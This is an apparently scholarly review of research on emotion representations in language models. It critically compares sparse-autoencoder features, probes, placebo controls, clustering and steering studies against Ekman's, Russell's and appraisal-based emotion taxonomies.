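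Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. They counted a feature as recurring if another run contained one whose direction had a cosine of at least 0.7 with it. On average, a feature recurred in about 75 per cent of the other runs. This is much better than 30 per cent, but the models and the numbers of features were different. The design also made a large difference:

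| Design | Features active per token | Variation explained | Features found in at least 95% of runs | Features found in at most 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The ReLU design gave the most consistent features but the least accurate reconstructions. Consistency is therefore not enough to show that a feature belongs to the model, since a design's strong assumptions could produce the same features every time.

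Removing the features that rarely recurred did much less damage to the reconstructions, and to the model's predictions, than removing stable ones, even after Gerasimov and colleagues allowed for how rarely the unstable features were active. Many of the unstable features responded to spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of their descriptions, compared with 11 per cent for stable features. More training reduced instability only up to a point, and about 8 per cent of features were still unstable after ten billion tokens.

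The unstable features differed from run to run, but together they occupied much the same region of activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this pattern with artificial data made from 100 known directions in 32 dimensions. Eighty were unrestricted, and the other 20 lay in one plane. Autoencoders almost always recovered the 80, but features for the 20 recurred only about a quarter of the time. The autoencoders found the plane in each run but divided it differently.

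Russell's circle is a crowded plane of this kind, with 28 emotion words in two dimensions. If a model arranged its emotion concepts like that, autoencoders trained with different seeds should find the same plane but divide it into different individual emotions. If the model gave anger, fear and sadness their own directions, as Ekman's view would suggest, features for those emotions should recur across seeds. Comparing emotion features across seeds would therefore be a useful test of the two accounts, without fitting anything to human ratings. Frequency would complicate the results, because unstable features tend to be rarer. A feature for awe could fail to recur just because few training texts express awe.

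### Broad and narrow features

If autoencoders found emotion families like Ekman's, an "angry" feature would be active whenever a more specific "furious" feature was.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026), Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues looked for concept hierarchies in autoencoders trained on image data. They mostly found two levels, although one design produced five or six. Some of the groupings were sensible, with hens and roosters under chickens, and chickens under birds, though the bird group also included angels. Another broad feature covered both swimming pools and billiard tables, probably because the vision model had learned from captions containing the word "pool".

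The narrow features often interfered with the broad ones. Sometimes a narrow feature was active while the broad one was not, which researchers call absorption. In milder cases, the broad feature grew weaker as the narrow one grew stronger. The training loss helps explain this, because if the direction for "furious" already contains what fury shares with other anger, also activating "angry" increases the penalty without improving the reconstruction. An "angry" feature might therefore fail to activate on some of the angriest passages.

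Building a hierarchy into the autoencoder didn't solve the problem. Broad and narrow features were active together as intended, but the narrow ones were hardly ever more specific in meaning. Grandien and colleagues found similar trends with three image encoders and attribute them more to the training methods than to the data. If they are right, emotion features in language models probably have the same problem, though the figures for images aren't reliable estimates for text.

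### How emotion words return after training

An autoencoder for a language model contains features for many things, from punctuation to the Byzantine Empire, so a researcher interested in emotion has to decide which ones count as emotion features. In *The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge*, Glover (2026) began with 16,384 features from a late layer of Gemma 3 1B. Glover ran the model on eight emotional texts (about hope, grief, rage, joy, fear, love, betrayal and awe) and eight neutral texts about subjects such as cooking and the weather. Glover kept the 310 features with activations above 5 on emotional text and below 1 on neutral text.

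Glover chose the eight emotions to cover pleasant and unpleasant, high and low arousal, and feelings about oneself and about others, which builds valence and arousal into the selection. Glover replies that the texts are only a way to collect features, since a passage about grief also activates features for loss, absence and loneliness. This is a fair point, and the 310 features can represent more than eight emotions, but the method can still miss some relevant features. None of the texts is about calm or boredom, and a feature for calm that was also active for a recipe would have failed the test. A feature for whether someone's plans are working out would also have failed if the text about scheduling activated it, although appraisal theorists would consider that feature central to emotion.

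The arrangement of the eight emotions also depended on how the vectors were processed. In the first version, awe was close to hope and joy. When Glover rebuilt each emotion's vector from the 50 features that differed most from the average, awe was in a tight group with grief, fear and rage. Glover explains the first grouping by the emotions' positive outlook and the second by their high arousal. Since either explanation could be used, almost any placement of awe would have seemed psychologically reasonable.

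Researchers can also reintroduce emotion words when they analyse the features they have kept. In *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for 26 categories from Cowen and Keltner's work in English and Chinese. For each category, they took up to ten closely associated words, such as "joyful" for joy, and kept every feature that any of these words activated. For English, this kept 8,249 of 16,384 features in Gemma 2 9B, about half, so it did not isolate emotion very well.

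Wu and colleagues then reduced the features to three dimensions with a method called CEBRA, using 9,215 English words and 6,780 Chinese ones. They gave CEBRA the emotion label of each word, and it learned to place words with the same label near one another. Each dimension correlated significantly with human ratings of both valence and arousal, and Wu and colleagues concluded that valence and arousal underpin the models' emotion spaces.

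The labels make this result hard to interpret. Words associated with joy are mostly pleasant and words associated with fear are mostly unpleasant, so a map that groups words by label will also group them partly by valence. Even if CEBRA had placed the 26 categories at random, their positions on an axis would often correlate with their average valence at around 0.2 in one direction or the other, and the positions of the words would show some of that correlation. Wu and colleagues had ratings for 7,178 of the English words, and if that many words are treated as independent, even a correlation of 0.05 is highly significant. Reducing the features without the labels would have been a much better test.

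Another of their analyses is more convincing. They trained probes to predict people's valence and arousal ratings of 13,915 English words and 11,310 Chinese words from feature activations. Features in both the English and the Chinese emotion space predicted the ratings about as well as the full set did, and better than features in neither. Probes trained on one language also worked on the other, though less accurately. The features therefore carry information about valence and arousal that isn't specific to one language. But these probes were trained on human ratings, so they have the same limits as other probes.

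### Naming a feature

After training, features have numbers but no names. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe the usual way of naming them. Researchers show a language model some texts in which a feature is strong and some in which it is weak, and ask what the first group has in common. To check the resulting description, they have a language model judge which texts fit it, then compare those judgements with the feature's activity.

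The name "anger" can pass this check even if "unfairness" would fit the texts equally well. The language model that names the feature has also learned everyday emotion words from people, so it is likely to use one.

Gerasimov and colleagues found a more serious weakness when they trained autoencoders on a version of GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Few of the features recurred across seeds, yet their automatic descriptions could still score highly. Presumably a random network still passes on information about which words it received, and a feature for a particular word is easy to describe. A good description therefore doesn't show that a model has learned the concept. Descriptions are still of some use, because GPT-5 could tell stable features from unstable ones with 88 per cent accuracy by reading only their descriptions.

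### Six labels and the features behind them

In *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?* (2026), Shu, Singh and ElSherief used autoencoder features to investigate why models recognise some emotions better than others. They began with Ekman's six labels and 9,870 texts whose writers had reported their own emotions. They gave seven models each text followed by "the emotion implied is:", and considered only the scores for the six labels. They then switched off features one at a time and measured how much the score for the relevant label changed.

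A few features had most of the influence, on average 251 per model across all layers and emotions. Fear and surprise each depended on a small number of strong features. Disgust depended on more features with weaker effects, and these were often active together with the anger features (correlation 0.48). When Shu and colleagues copied disgust activations into texts about other emotions, the models frequently answered "anger".

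Switching the features off changed what the models did, which is better evidence than a map of features. In the last layers of Gemma 2 9B, switching them off could reverse about 80 per cent of the correct answers for an emotion. But this result doesn't fully explain the models' mistakes. The models recognised disgust poorly, with an average F1 of 0.42, and surprise even worse, at 0.32, although surprise had some of the most concentrated features. Shu and colleagues suggest that the models do badly on surprise because its features are often active alongside those for joy.

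The six labels also affected which features could appear in the results. Shu and colleagues calculated how evenly each feature's influence was spread across the labels:

*spread = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + p₆ ln p₆) ÷ ln 6*

Each *p* is the share of the feature's total effect that falls on one label, whether the effect raises or lowers the score. A feature that affects one label has a spread of 0, and one that affects all six equally has a spread of 1. The researchers kept the group with low spreads. Suppose a feature for unpleasantness raised the scores for anger, disgust, fear and sadness equally, lowered the score for joy by the same amount and left surprise unchanged. Its spread would be ln 5 ÷ ln 6, or about 0.90, so the procedure would probably discard it. This helps explain why the remaining features look more like Ekman's emotions than Russell's dimensions.

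The selection suited their purpose, which was to explain answers about six emotions, not to test whether models have six. They also acknowledge that a person who reports disgust may also be angry, so some of the overlap may come from the writers rather than the models.

### Can the features show something nobody listed?

Peng and colleagues concede that simpler methods are often better than autoencoders when a researcher already knows which concept to look for. They cite a comparison across 113 classification tasks, including recognising happy tweets, in which classifiers that used autoencoder features did no better than classifiers that used the model's activations directly. But they argue that autoencoders are more useful when the researcher doesn't know what to look for, because an autoencoder produces a long list of candidates that nobody had to specify.

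"Unknown" here means that the researcher could not have named the relevant concept beforehand, even if the concept is familiar. For example, someone may know what surprise is without knowing that it predicts which headlines people click on. This is a reasonable standard, and a difference-of-means vector can't meet it, because it is computed from a label that the researcher supplied.

Shu and colleagues, for example, took texts that the models had classified as joy, sadness or disgust and used k-means to group them by which features were active. In some models, joy divided into pleasure in company or experiences and pleasure in achievements or rewards. Disgust sometimes divided into revulsion at contamination or the body and revulsion at people's behaviour. Sadness mostly remained a single group centred on loss. None of these subdivisions was among the six labels, but the active features differed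 enough between them for the groups to appear.

The evidence for the subdivisions is thin. K-means always returns groups, the researchers named these by reading the most typical texts, and the pattern did not appear in every model. They also didn't test whether autoencoders trained with other seeds would produce the same groups. More importantly, they sorted the texts by emotion before looking for groups, so they could find divisions within joy or disgust but not one that ran across several emotions. For instance, anger at a colleague and disgust at a cheat both involve someone to blame. If a model has a feature for blame, a search that starts by separating anger from disgust is likely to record it as an overlap between two emotions.

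## Comparing emotion taxonomies with rival and invented ones

Most studies of emotion in language models compare a taxonomy with chance. Choi and Weber and Hollowell, for example, did this by shuffling their emotion labels. Ekman's families, Russell's circle and a crude division into pleasant and unpleasant feelings would probably all pass such a test.

Running the same analysis on other taxonomies is more informative. Some should be serious rivals, and others should be placebos, made up of invented categories that nobody expects a model to use. If the invented categories do nearly as well as anger, fear and joy, the original result depended little on those particular emotions.

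### Control tasks

The best-known placebo comes from research on grammar. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked what it means when a probe can read a word's part of speech from a model's activations. The activations might contain grammatical information, or the probe might simply have memorised that "dog" is a noun. To find out, they invented a control task in which every word in the vocabulary receives one of the same 45 tags at random and keeps it in every sentence. Grammar doesn't help with this task, so a probe can do well only by memorising words. They then calculated

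*selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task*

They tested two kinds of probe on ELMo, an early language model. A linear probe, which only weights and adds up the numbers in an activation, got 97.2 per cent of the real tags right and 71.2 per cent of the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network got 97.3 per cent of the real tags right and 92.8 per cent of the random ones, for a selectivity of 4.5. Because the network could learn most of the random tags too, its accuracy on the real ones was weak evidence about ELMo.

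The control task also changed the comparison between layers. ELMo's first layer did slightly better than its second on the real tags, but the second had the higher selectivity, 31.4 compared with 26.0. Someone looking only at accuracy would have concluded that the first layer represented grammar better.

Other researchers have criticised the control task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but has only one tag in the control task, which may make the task too easy. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a method that got 74.48 per cent of random tags right and therefore looked unselective, although the paper's other tests suggested otherwise. One likely reason for the high score is that activations reveal which word the model is processing, and the word determines the random tag. Low selectivity can therefore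 mean that the probe is too powerful or just that words are easy to identify.

Emotion probes need a control that keeps the labels people chose but groups them into families at random. One invented family might contain gratitude, fear and annoyance, and another pride, grief and curiosity. A probe could learn these families by recognising the individual emotions in them. If it recognised Ekman's families only slightly better, that success would mostly show that the model distinguishes individual emotions. Giving each text its own random label would make the control too easy to beat, because no probe could predict the labels of new texts.

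### Placebos for emotion vectors

A difference of means involves no classifier that could memorise the answers, but the researcher still chooses the texts. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) shows how much this choice can matter. The directions in this study were meant to detect whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Each was the difference between average activations on prompts that announce a test and those on prompts that resemble ordinary use. Noël wrote six versions of each kind of framing, which made 36 pairs, and kept the task inside the prompt the same.

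Two directions built from the same pair of framings but different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, compared with only 0.37 when the framings differed. Noël also compared four models of different sizes. Scores rose with model size under one pair of framings (a correlation of 0.94) and fell under another (−0.82). Even a direction built to contain no information about testing recovered much of the scores other researchers had published, because the two sets of test prompts also differed in superficial ways.

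Researchers should therefore run the whole procedure on a placebo emotion, starting with the stories. They could invent an emotion that consists of joy in stories about neighbours and anger in stories about work, have a model write 1,200 stories about it, and compute its vector. If that vector passed the same checks as the one for "angry", the checks would be too easy to pass.

Some studies use controls with less meaning. *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* (2026) computed a valence axis from nine emotion stories and used it to tell positive from negative texts. A randomly chosen positive text scored higher than a negative one more than 83 per cent of the time. This fell to about 52 per cent when the researchers replaced the stories' content words with made-up words but kept the grammar. Random directions gave 51 per cent. The axis must therefore depend on the stories'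 meaning, but the test doesn't show whether the relevant meaning is pleasant emotion or just good news.

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) used shuffled labels as a control. The researchers randomly swapped which examples were labeled as showing a personality trait, recomputed the vector and added it to the model's activations. The new vector had almost no effect on the trait. This is reassuring, but it was an easy test for the real vector to pass, because shuffling leaves little difference between the two groups of examples.

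*Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models* (Shou and Guan, 2026) uses the day of the week as a placebo in a study of the jealousy people feel when someone else outdoes them. Shou and Guan looked for two causes that psychologists have proposed: the other person's superiority, and how important the activity is to one's sense of self. For each cause, they had Gemini 3 Pro write 200 pairs of scenarios that differed only in that respect. They did the same for the placebo, with pairs that differed only in whether the day was Tuesday or Thursday. A model can represent this difference, but the day shouldn't affect jealousy.

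An irrelevant factor like Tuesday is a good check on whether the analysis would identify any factor as a cause, but it is easy to outperform. Scenarios with a superior rival are unpleasant whether or not anyone is jealous, because the protagonist does badly while someone else excels. Comparing superiority with general unpleasantness would therefore be a much harder test than comparing it with Tuesday.

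### An invented example

Suppose that a researcher has vectors for 171 emotion words and wants to know how well ten families of emotion, taken from psychology, describe their arrangement. All the results in this example are invented, except for the chance level, which follows from the formula. The researcher calculates how much of the variation among the vectors lies between families:

*share explained = sum over families of (words in family × squared distance from family average to overall average) ÷ sum over words of (squared distance from word to overall average)*

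The share is 100 per cent if the words within each family all have the same vector, and 0 per cent if all the family averages are identical. The ten families explain 48 per cent.

Random families also explain some of the variation, because their averages differ by luck. If the researcher assigns the words to families at random many times, the average share is

*(families − 1) ÷ (words − 1) = 9/170 ≈ 5.3%*

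This average is the same whether the families are equal or unequal in size. The formula also holds at the extremes, where a single family explains nothing and 171 one-word families explain everything.

The researcher now builds a rival taxonomy from human ratings of valence and arousal. Without looking at the vectors, they sort the words into ten groups of words with similar ratings, keeping the groups the same sizes as the families. "Furious" and "terrified" may end up together because both describe unpleasant, high-arousal states.

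| How the researcher formed the ten groups | Share of variation explained (invented) |
|---|---|
| At random | 5.3% on average |
| From ratings of valence and arousal | 34% |
| From psychologists' families | 48% |

The families' apparent advantage over chance is about 43 points. Someone who knew only how pleasant and how activated each emotion is could have gained 29 of those points, so only the remaining 14 support categories.

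Another dimension might account for even those 14 points. If the researcher added dominance ratings and the new groups explained 45 per cent, the families would be only three points ahead.

The comparison can be unfair to dimensions too. Cutting a continuous space into ten groups treats all the words in a group as identical, which a supporter of Russell would not do. The researcher could instead predict each word's vector directly from the word's valence and arousal ratings. A linear prediction from two ratings can't explain more of the variance than the first two principal components do, which is about 40 per cent in Gemma 2 27B. Ten families have more freedom, since their averages can differ in up to nine independent directions. The placebo should have the same freedom as the taxonomy it is compared with, so for two scales it would be two sets of random ratings, which explain 2/170, or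 1.2 per cent, of the variance on average.

A stricter placebo would swap family labels only between words with nearly the same valence and arousal. "Furious" could change places with "terrified" but not with "serene". The invented families would then have almost the same valence and arousal as the real ones, but would lose whatever else the members of a real family share. If the real families still did clearly better, valence and arousal could not explain the difference.

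### Why clusters need new texts

The researcher might also want to compare the ten families with ten clusters found by k-means. This comparison is unfair if both are scored on the same 171 vectors, because k-means fits its clusters to those vectors to make the share of variance explained as large as possible. Its clusters will almost certainly score higher than any list from psychology.

A fairer approach is to find the clusters first, then compute new vectors from new stories and score both taxonomies on those. The new stories should cover new topics and, ideally, come from a different writer. Splitting the existing stories in half would be too easy a test, because with 600 stories per word in each half, the two sets of vectors would be almost the same and would share any quirks of the writer or topics.

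If clusters explain a high share of the variation in new texts, they summarise the arrangement of the vectors well, but this doesn't show that emotions come in separate kinds. Suppose the vectors were spread evenly along a straight line, with no gaps. Ten clusters would divide the line into ten equal stretches and explain 99 per cent of the variation. If the words kept their places on the line in the new texts, the clusters would keep this advantage there.

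### Seven models and 36,308 Reddit comments

In *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations*, Iyer, Koyejo and Shani (2026) compared three sets of labels on the same 36,308 GoEmotions comments, each with a single label. The most detailed set has 28 labels (27 emotions and neutral), the next has seven (Ekman's six emotions and neutral), and the broadest has four (positive, negative, ambiguous and neutral). They tested seven Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with about one to nine billion parameters.

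Iyer and colleagues first asked the models to name the emotion in each text without giving them a list of options. The models gave the GoEmotions label only 8 to 16 per cent of the time. For example, the smallest Llama responded to "Btw–I love your flair!" with "Positive Emotional State" when the expected answer was "love". Many such answers are reasonable but not on the list. The researchers then gave the models the list, trained probes on their activations, and used k-means to see how many clusters each set of labels needed.

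| Labels | Correct answers with a list (six larger models) | Probe score (F1) | Clusters needed for 95% of the best match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 20.6–26.5% | 0.36–0.40 | 13–17 |
| 7 | 35.9–43.9% | 0.51–0.56 | 3–6 |
| 4 | 45.9–49.6% | 0.62–0.65 | 2–4 |

Anyone does better with fewer options, so the first two columns of results don't show that models think about emotion in broad terms. Iyer and colleagues showed the effect of fewer options by converting each of the models' answers from the list of 28 to positive, negative, ambiguous or neutral. In five of the six larger models, the converted answers scored at least as well as answers to a direct question about the four options. A similar check would help with the probes. If randomly merging the 28 labels into seven groups also raised the score to about 0.5, the improvement could not be attributed to Ekman's families.

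The clusters are more informative because k-means did not use the labels. Iyer and colleagues tried between 2 and 35 clusters and measured how well separated they were with a statistic called the silhouette:

*silhouette = (b − a) ÷ the larger of a and b*

Here *a* is a comment's average distance from the rest of its own cluster, and *b* is its average distance from the nearest other cluster. In all seven models, the average silhouette was highest with two clusters. These mostly separated positive from negative comments, with a balanced accuracy of 78 to 84 per cent (chance is 50 per cent). Neutral and ambiguous comments did not fit clearly into either cluster.

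This doesn't mean that the models have two kinds of emotion. Points spread evenly along a line, with no gaps, would have an average silhouette of about 0.63 with two clusters and 0.54 with ten. The score is higher with two because each cluster then has a neighbour on only one side. Iyer and colleagues are right to describe the result as a dominant broad division rather than two categories. The division's close relation to valence is a stronger finding than the number of clusters.

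The clusters matched the 28 labels much less well. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance, agreement peaked at 0.17 to 0.21, always in the last quarter or so of the layers. The average activations for the 28 labels still spread over the equivalent of 8 to 12 dimensions, out of a possible 27. The models' activations therefore contain far more than a scale from pleasant to unpleasant, although they divide most clearly along that scale.

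### A placebo test of Ekman's families

Iyer and colleagues also checked whether labels from the same Ekman family tended to share clusters. With 28 clusters, two comments with the same label fell in the same cluster 14 to 18 per cent of the time. This happened 5 to 6 per cent of the time for different labels from the same family, such as fear and nervousness, and about 3 per cent of the time for labels from different families. They then invented families by randomly reassigning the labels while keeping the family sizes. In every model, labels from the same real family shared clusters significantly more often than labels from the same invented family.

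This is a real placebo test, but valence gives Ekman's families a large advantage in it. GoEmotions puts all 12 positive emotions in the joy family, which accounts for 66 of the 86 same-family pairs. The other 20 also match in sentiment, so all the same-family pairs do, compared with only 41 of the 292 pairs from different families. If labels with the same sentiment shared clusters 2.4 times as often as other labels, and families made no further difference, same-family pairs would still share clusters about twice as often as the rest, which is within the range of 1.7 to 2.2 times that Iyer and colleagues found.

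There is some evidence that valence isn't the whole explanation. When the researchers gave each family equal weight, so that joy no longer dominated, the advantage of the real families grew to between 2 and 3.5 times its former size. We would not expect this if the advantage came from valence alone. But a fifth of the new score depends on a single pair, fear and nervousness, which was among the three most closely associated pairs in every model. Shuffling the family labels among only the negative emotions would be a useful check.

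The clustering method also matters. With a method that repeatedly merges the most similar groups, the real families had an advantage in 35 to 93 per cent of settings, depending on the model.

### What limits the Reddit results

The researchers asked the models to identify the emotion in each comment, rather than just read it, and used the activation at the end of the prompt, where the model was about to answer. In the smallest Llama, this raised the best match with the 28 labels from 0.11 to 0.17. Averaging over the words of the comment instead lowered it to 0.05. The main results therefore describe how models organise comments when asked about emotion, which may play a much smaller part otherwise.

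The labels are also unevenly distributed. More than a third of the comments (12,823) are neutral, while only 39 are labeled grief and 51 pride. Common labels have the most influence on k-means clusters, so grief was very unlikely to get its own. Iyer and colleagues did not repeat the full analysis with balanced classes or without the neutral comments.

The data also depended on the taxonomy. GoEmotions revised its categories over several rounds, dropping emotions that were rare or hard to distinguish. Iyer and colleagues then kept only comments with one label, which removed mixed feelings. A comment that expresses both anger and sadness would have been particularly useful for testing whether the boundary between the two is sharp.

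They describe their result as "overcompression" relative to GoEmotions, but people's labels in that dataset also group into broad sentiments. A model that puts fear near nervousness may be reproducing how people use these words. Without comparable judgements from people, we can't tell whether the models have merged emotions that people tell apart or GoEmotions has more categories than people reliably distinguish.

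### Sharper boundaries than people draw

In its latest revision, *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) compares eight language models with people. It uses 270 short scenarios about 15 emotions, such as guilt, hope and contempt. The researchers asked 72 people in the United States to imagine being in each of 30 scenarios and feeling a named emotion, then to rate the situation on 17 appraisals, including how fair it was, who was responsible and how much effort it required. They gave the models the same questions.

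The researchers represented each emotion as a cloud of points, with one point per scenario and one dimension per appraisal. They measured the distances between the clouds for different emotions. To measure variation within an emotion, they repeatedly split its scenarios into random halves and compared the halves. For every model, different emotions were further apart than for people, and scenarios about the same emotion were more alike.

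A classifier identifying the emotion from the appraisals alone had an F1 score of 0.63 to 0.80 with models' ratings and 0.26 with people's. When choosing between only two emotions, it was right 94 to 97 per cent of the time for models and 76 per cent for people. Models also agreed with one another about each emotion more closely than groups of people did. This suggests that a model's emotion word and its appraisals contain nearly the same information, whereas people's appraisals differ across many situations that they give the same name.

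Human and model ratings are hard to compare because each scenario has about four human ratings, usually from different people, whereas a single model rates all 270. Differences between people therefore make the scenarios look more varied in the human ratings. The averaged human ratings have a reliability of 0.44, so more than half of their variation reflects disagreement between raters rather than differences between scenarios. The researchers report that their findings hold after controlling for this noise, but the exact size of the gap is probably less trustworthy than its direction.

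Naming the emotion might have led the models to produce stereotyped ratings. When the researchers removed the name, models interpreted the scenario as a different emotion 47 per cent of the time on average. Their boundaries became less sharp but remained sharper than people's, even for the scenarios they interpreted as intended. Asking models to answer as people from different countries made almost no difference. Giving them personalities made the boundaries less sharp, but the personalities with the largest effects also moved the ratings further from human ones.

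The researchers also examined several stages in the training of OLMo 3 7B. Variation within each emotion was below the human level from the start. The distance between emotions also began below it, and changed most after a later training stage that emphasised reasoning. This may mean that models learn uniform concepts from text and separate them more clearly afterwards. Or the early model may have been bad at the task and given similar ratings to everything, which would make both measures small.

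Barrett expects instances of the same emotion to vary with the situation and the person, and the human ratings fit this better than the models' ratings do. Models seem to have a typical pattern for each emotion, which is closer to Ekman's idea of a theme with variations. This difference is not a problem for the constructionist account of people, because a constructionist might well expect a model's concept of guilt, for example, to be more uniform than a person's. The model learned the concept from written descriptions and has no body or personal history to make one occasion of guilt differ from another.

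The finding could matter when comparing anger at a colleague with anger at a wrongful conviction. People may see quite different levels of effort and control in the two situations, while a model may give both the ratings it associates with anger. The study doesn't test that pair, but its 22 anger scenarios could show which appraisals vary too little.

These results may differ from those of the Reddit study, in which the 28 emotions formed no clear clusters, because the tasks were very different. In the appraisal study, the researchers had screened the scenarios so that each would clearly evoke its emotion, and most of the results come from prompts that named the emotion. Reddit comments are short and often ambiguous, and the model had to infer the emotion. The appraisal study also used ratings, not activations. A model could have a very definite concept of guilt and still have difficulty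 identifying whether a particular comment expresses it. Iyer and colleagues similarly distinguish between having a concept available and organising texts by it.

### Comparing theories on different data

Ciani, Schweiger and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Study on Affective Cues in Text Embeddings*, tested three theories on 12 text encoders, which are models that turn a text into a single list of numbers. They trained predictors on these numbers and chose a separate dataset for each theory:

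| Theory | Texts | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Valence, arousal and dominance | About 55,000 words and phrases | 67.7% of variation in human ratings explained |
| Plutchik's eight emotions | Almost 6,000 words | 54.0% of variation in human ratings explained |
| Ekman's six emotions and neutral | About 54,000 Reddit comments | F1 of 0.60 |

To avoid inflated scores on the two word lists, Ciani and colleagues grouped words with related meanings and never divided a group between the training and test data. Otherwise, if "calm" were in the training data and "peaceful" in the test data, a predictor could succeed by copying the rating of a near neighbour.

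The table doesn't show which theory is best. An F1 of 0.60 can't be compared directly with 67.7 per cent of variation. The two word lists use the same statistic, but one has about nine times as many entries and requires only three predictions per word instead of eight. Ciani and colleagues suggest that these differences explain Plutchik's lower score. The ranking of the encoders also depends on the dataset. With the same kind of predictor, KaLM v2 came first on both word lists but sixth on the Reddit comments.

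To compare the theories, a researcher would have to score them all on the same texts. The two word lists probably share many words, and the researcher could use each set of ratings to predict the numbers that one encoder produces for those words. Repeating the test with random ratings on three or eight scales would show how much of each score came from the number of scales.

*Bridging the behavior-neural gap* (Du, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compared emotion categories with dimensions without giving the models either set of labels during the task. The study used 2,180 of Cowen and Keltner's video clips. In each trial, a model picked the odd one out of three clips. Llama 3.1 made more than 5.5 million choices from written descriptions, and Qwen2-VL made 7.1 million from the videos. The researchers found the 30 components that best predicted each model's choices, and compared them with people's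 ratings of the clips on 34 emotion words and 14 scales.

They conclude that the models organise emotion mainly by category but also use dimensions. Fifteen of Llama's components and 13 of Qwen's combined the two. For example, one of Llama's components was strong for car crashes and corresponded both to horror and to the low end of one of the scales.

The method for finding components somewhat favours categories. Each component can only be zero or positive, so a scale running from unpleasant to pleasant would probably become two components, one for each end. The researchers also counted a component as interpretable if its correlation with any of the ratings was above 0.1, a very low threshold. There were more than twice as many emotion words as scales, so a component had more chances to match a word than a scale.

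A comparison in the study partly answers this objection. Du and colleagues simulated odd-one-out choices from people's category ratings and, separately, from their ratings on the scales. The category ratings produced components that matched emotion words, and the scale ratings produced components that matched scales. The method can therefore detect dimensions when they organise the choices. However, the study lacks a placebo unrelated to emotion. If models had chosen the video that looked most different, many components might still have matched emotion words, because cute animals tend to evoke adoration and car crashes tend to evoke horror.

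### Decodable and organising

When a model's activations are divided into a few groups, valence fits the groups best, since the two clearest groups of Reddit comments mostly follow it in every model that Iyer and colleagues tested. Ekman's families do better than random families of the same sizes, though much of that advantage may come from valence. Emotion words describe the models' choices between videos better than scales do, with many mixtures of emotions. Appraisals identify well which emotion a model is representing, but the appraisal study did not compare them with another set of scales.

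Probes don't clearly single out one taxonomy, because they succeed to some degree with every one that researchers have tried. A distinction is decodable if a probe can recover it from the activations, and organising if it accounts for much of how the activations are arranged. If a library shelves its books by subject, a reader can still find each book's publication year by opening it, but the years don't explain where the books are. In the Reddit study, the 28 emotions are partly decodable, and valence organises the comments most.

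Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, give an example from speech. A probe on a speech model identified the speaker with 94.5 per cent accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3 per cent. This does not show that the speaker matters more to the model, because the two tasks differ in difficulty and in the number of possible answers. Shen and colleagues therefore reverse the probe. They predict the activations from all the features together, then leave out one set at a time:

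*contribution of a set = variation left unexplained without it − variation left unexplained with all sets*

Researchers score the predictions on data they did not use for fitting. The method makes different features comparable and measures only what each one explains beyond the others. Horikawa and colleagues did something similar when they predicted brain activity by adding emotion words to scales. For the Reddit comments, a researcher could describe each comment by its Ekman family, its valence and arousal, and the words it contains. If leaving out the families barely changed the predictions, the families would still be decodable but would add almost nothing to an account of how the model arranges the comments.

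A distinction's large share of the variation in activations doesn't show that the model relies on it more than on other distinctions. *Representation biases* (2025) describes a small network trained to report two features of its input, one easy to compute and one hard. Both features had the same role in the final layer, but the easy one accounted for more than 50 per cent of the variation in the activations just before the output, and the hard one for only about 5 per cent. Valence may dominate emotion vectors for a similar reason, because telling good news from bad is easier than telling guilt from shame. The difference between guilt and shame could account for very little of the variation and still determine whether a model advises someone to apologise.

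## What steering shows about an emotion category

A map of emotion vectors can't show whether a model uses them, so researchers add a vector to the activations and see what changes. If adding the "angry" vector makes a model write angrily, then something in the vector affects what the model writes, but this doesn't establish that anger is one of the model's own concepts.

For a small enough dose, the change in any behaviour is roughly

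*effect ≈ strength × (g·v)*

Here *v* is the steering vector and *g* is the direction in activation space that changes the behaviour fastest. If *v* is the sum of a valence part and everything else, *g·v* also has two parts, and the experiment measures only their sum. An "angry" vector could make a model hostile through its negative valence alone. If so, the vectors for "afraid" and "sad" would have much the same effect.

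Some experiments test only for a change in pleasantness. Choi and Weber steered a model given a prompt with no meaningful content, and mainly predicted that people would rate the text as positive after steering towards joy and negative after steering towards an unpleasant emotion. A "joy" vector that represented only pleasantness could pass this test.

Xing and colleagues ran a harder test. They computed vectors for Ekman's six emotions from photographs of faces, added them to Qwen3-VL, and measured how likely the model was to name each emotion. Adding a vector multiplied the probability of the matching emotion by roughly 140 to 210, depending on the collection of photographs, while the other five became less likely on average. But that average can hide increases in the most similar emotions. If the "anger" vector mostly represented unpleasantness, it might also raise fear and disgust while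 lowering happiness so much that the average still fell.

### Preferences and a single axis

Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether emotion vectors affect what Claude Sonnet 4.5 says it would prefer to do. They wrote descriptions of 64 activities and asked Claude to choose between each pair in both orders, for a total of 4,032 questions. They converted the choices into Elo scores. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score high (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" vector tended to score low (−0.74).

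The researchers then steered with 35 of the vectors, one at a time. They added each vector at the words describing half of the activities and left the other half unsteered. The added vector was large, about half the typical size of an activation. "Blissful" raised the preference scores of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. Across the 35 vectors, the steering effect correlated at 0.85 with the vector's original correlation with preference.

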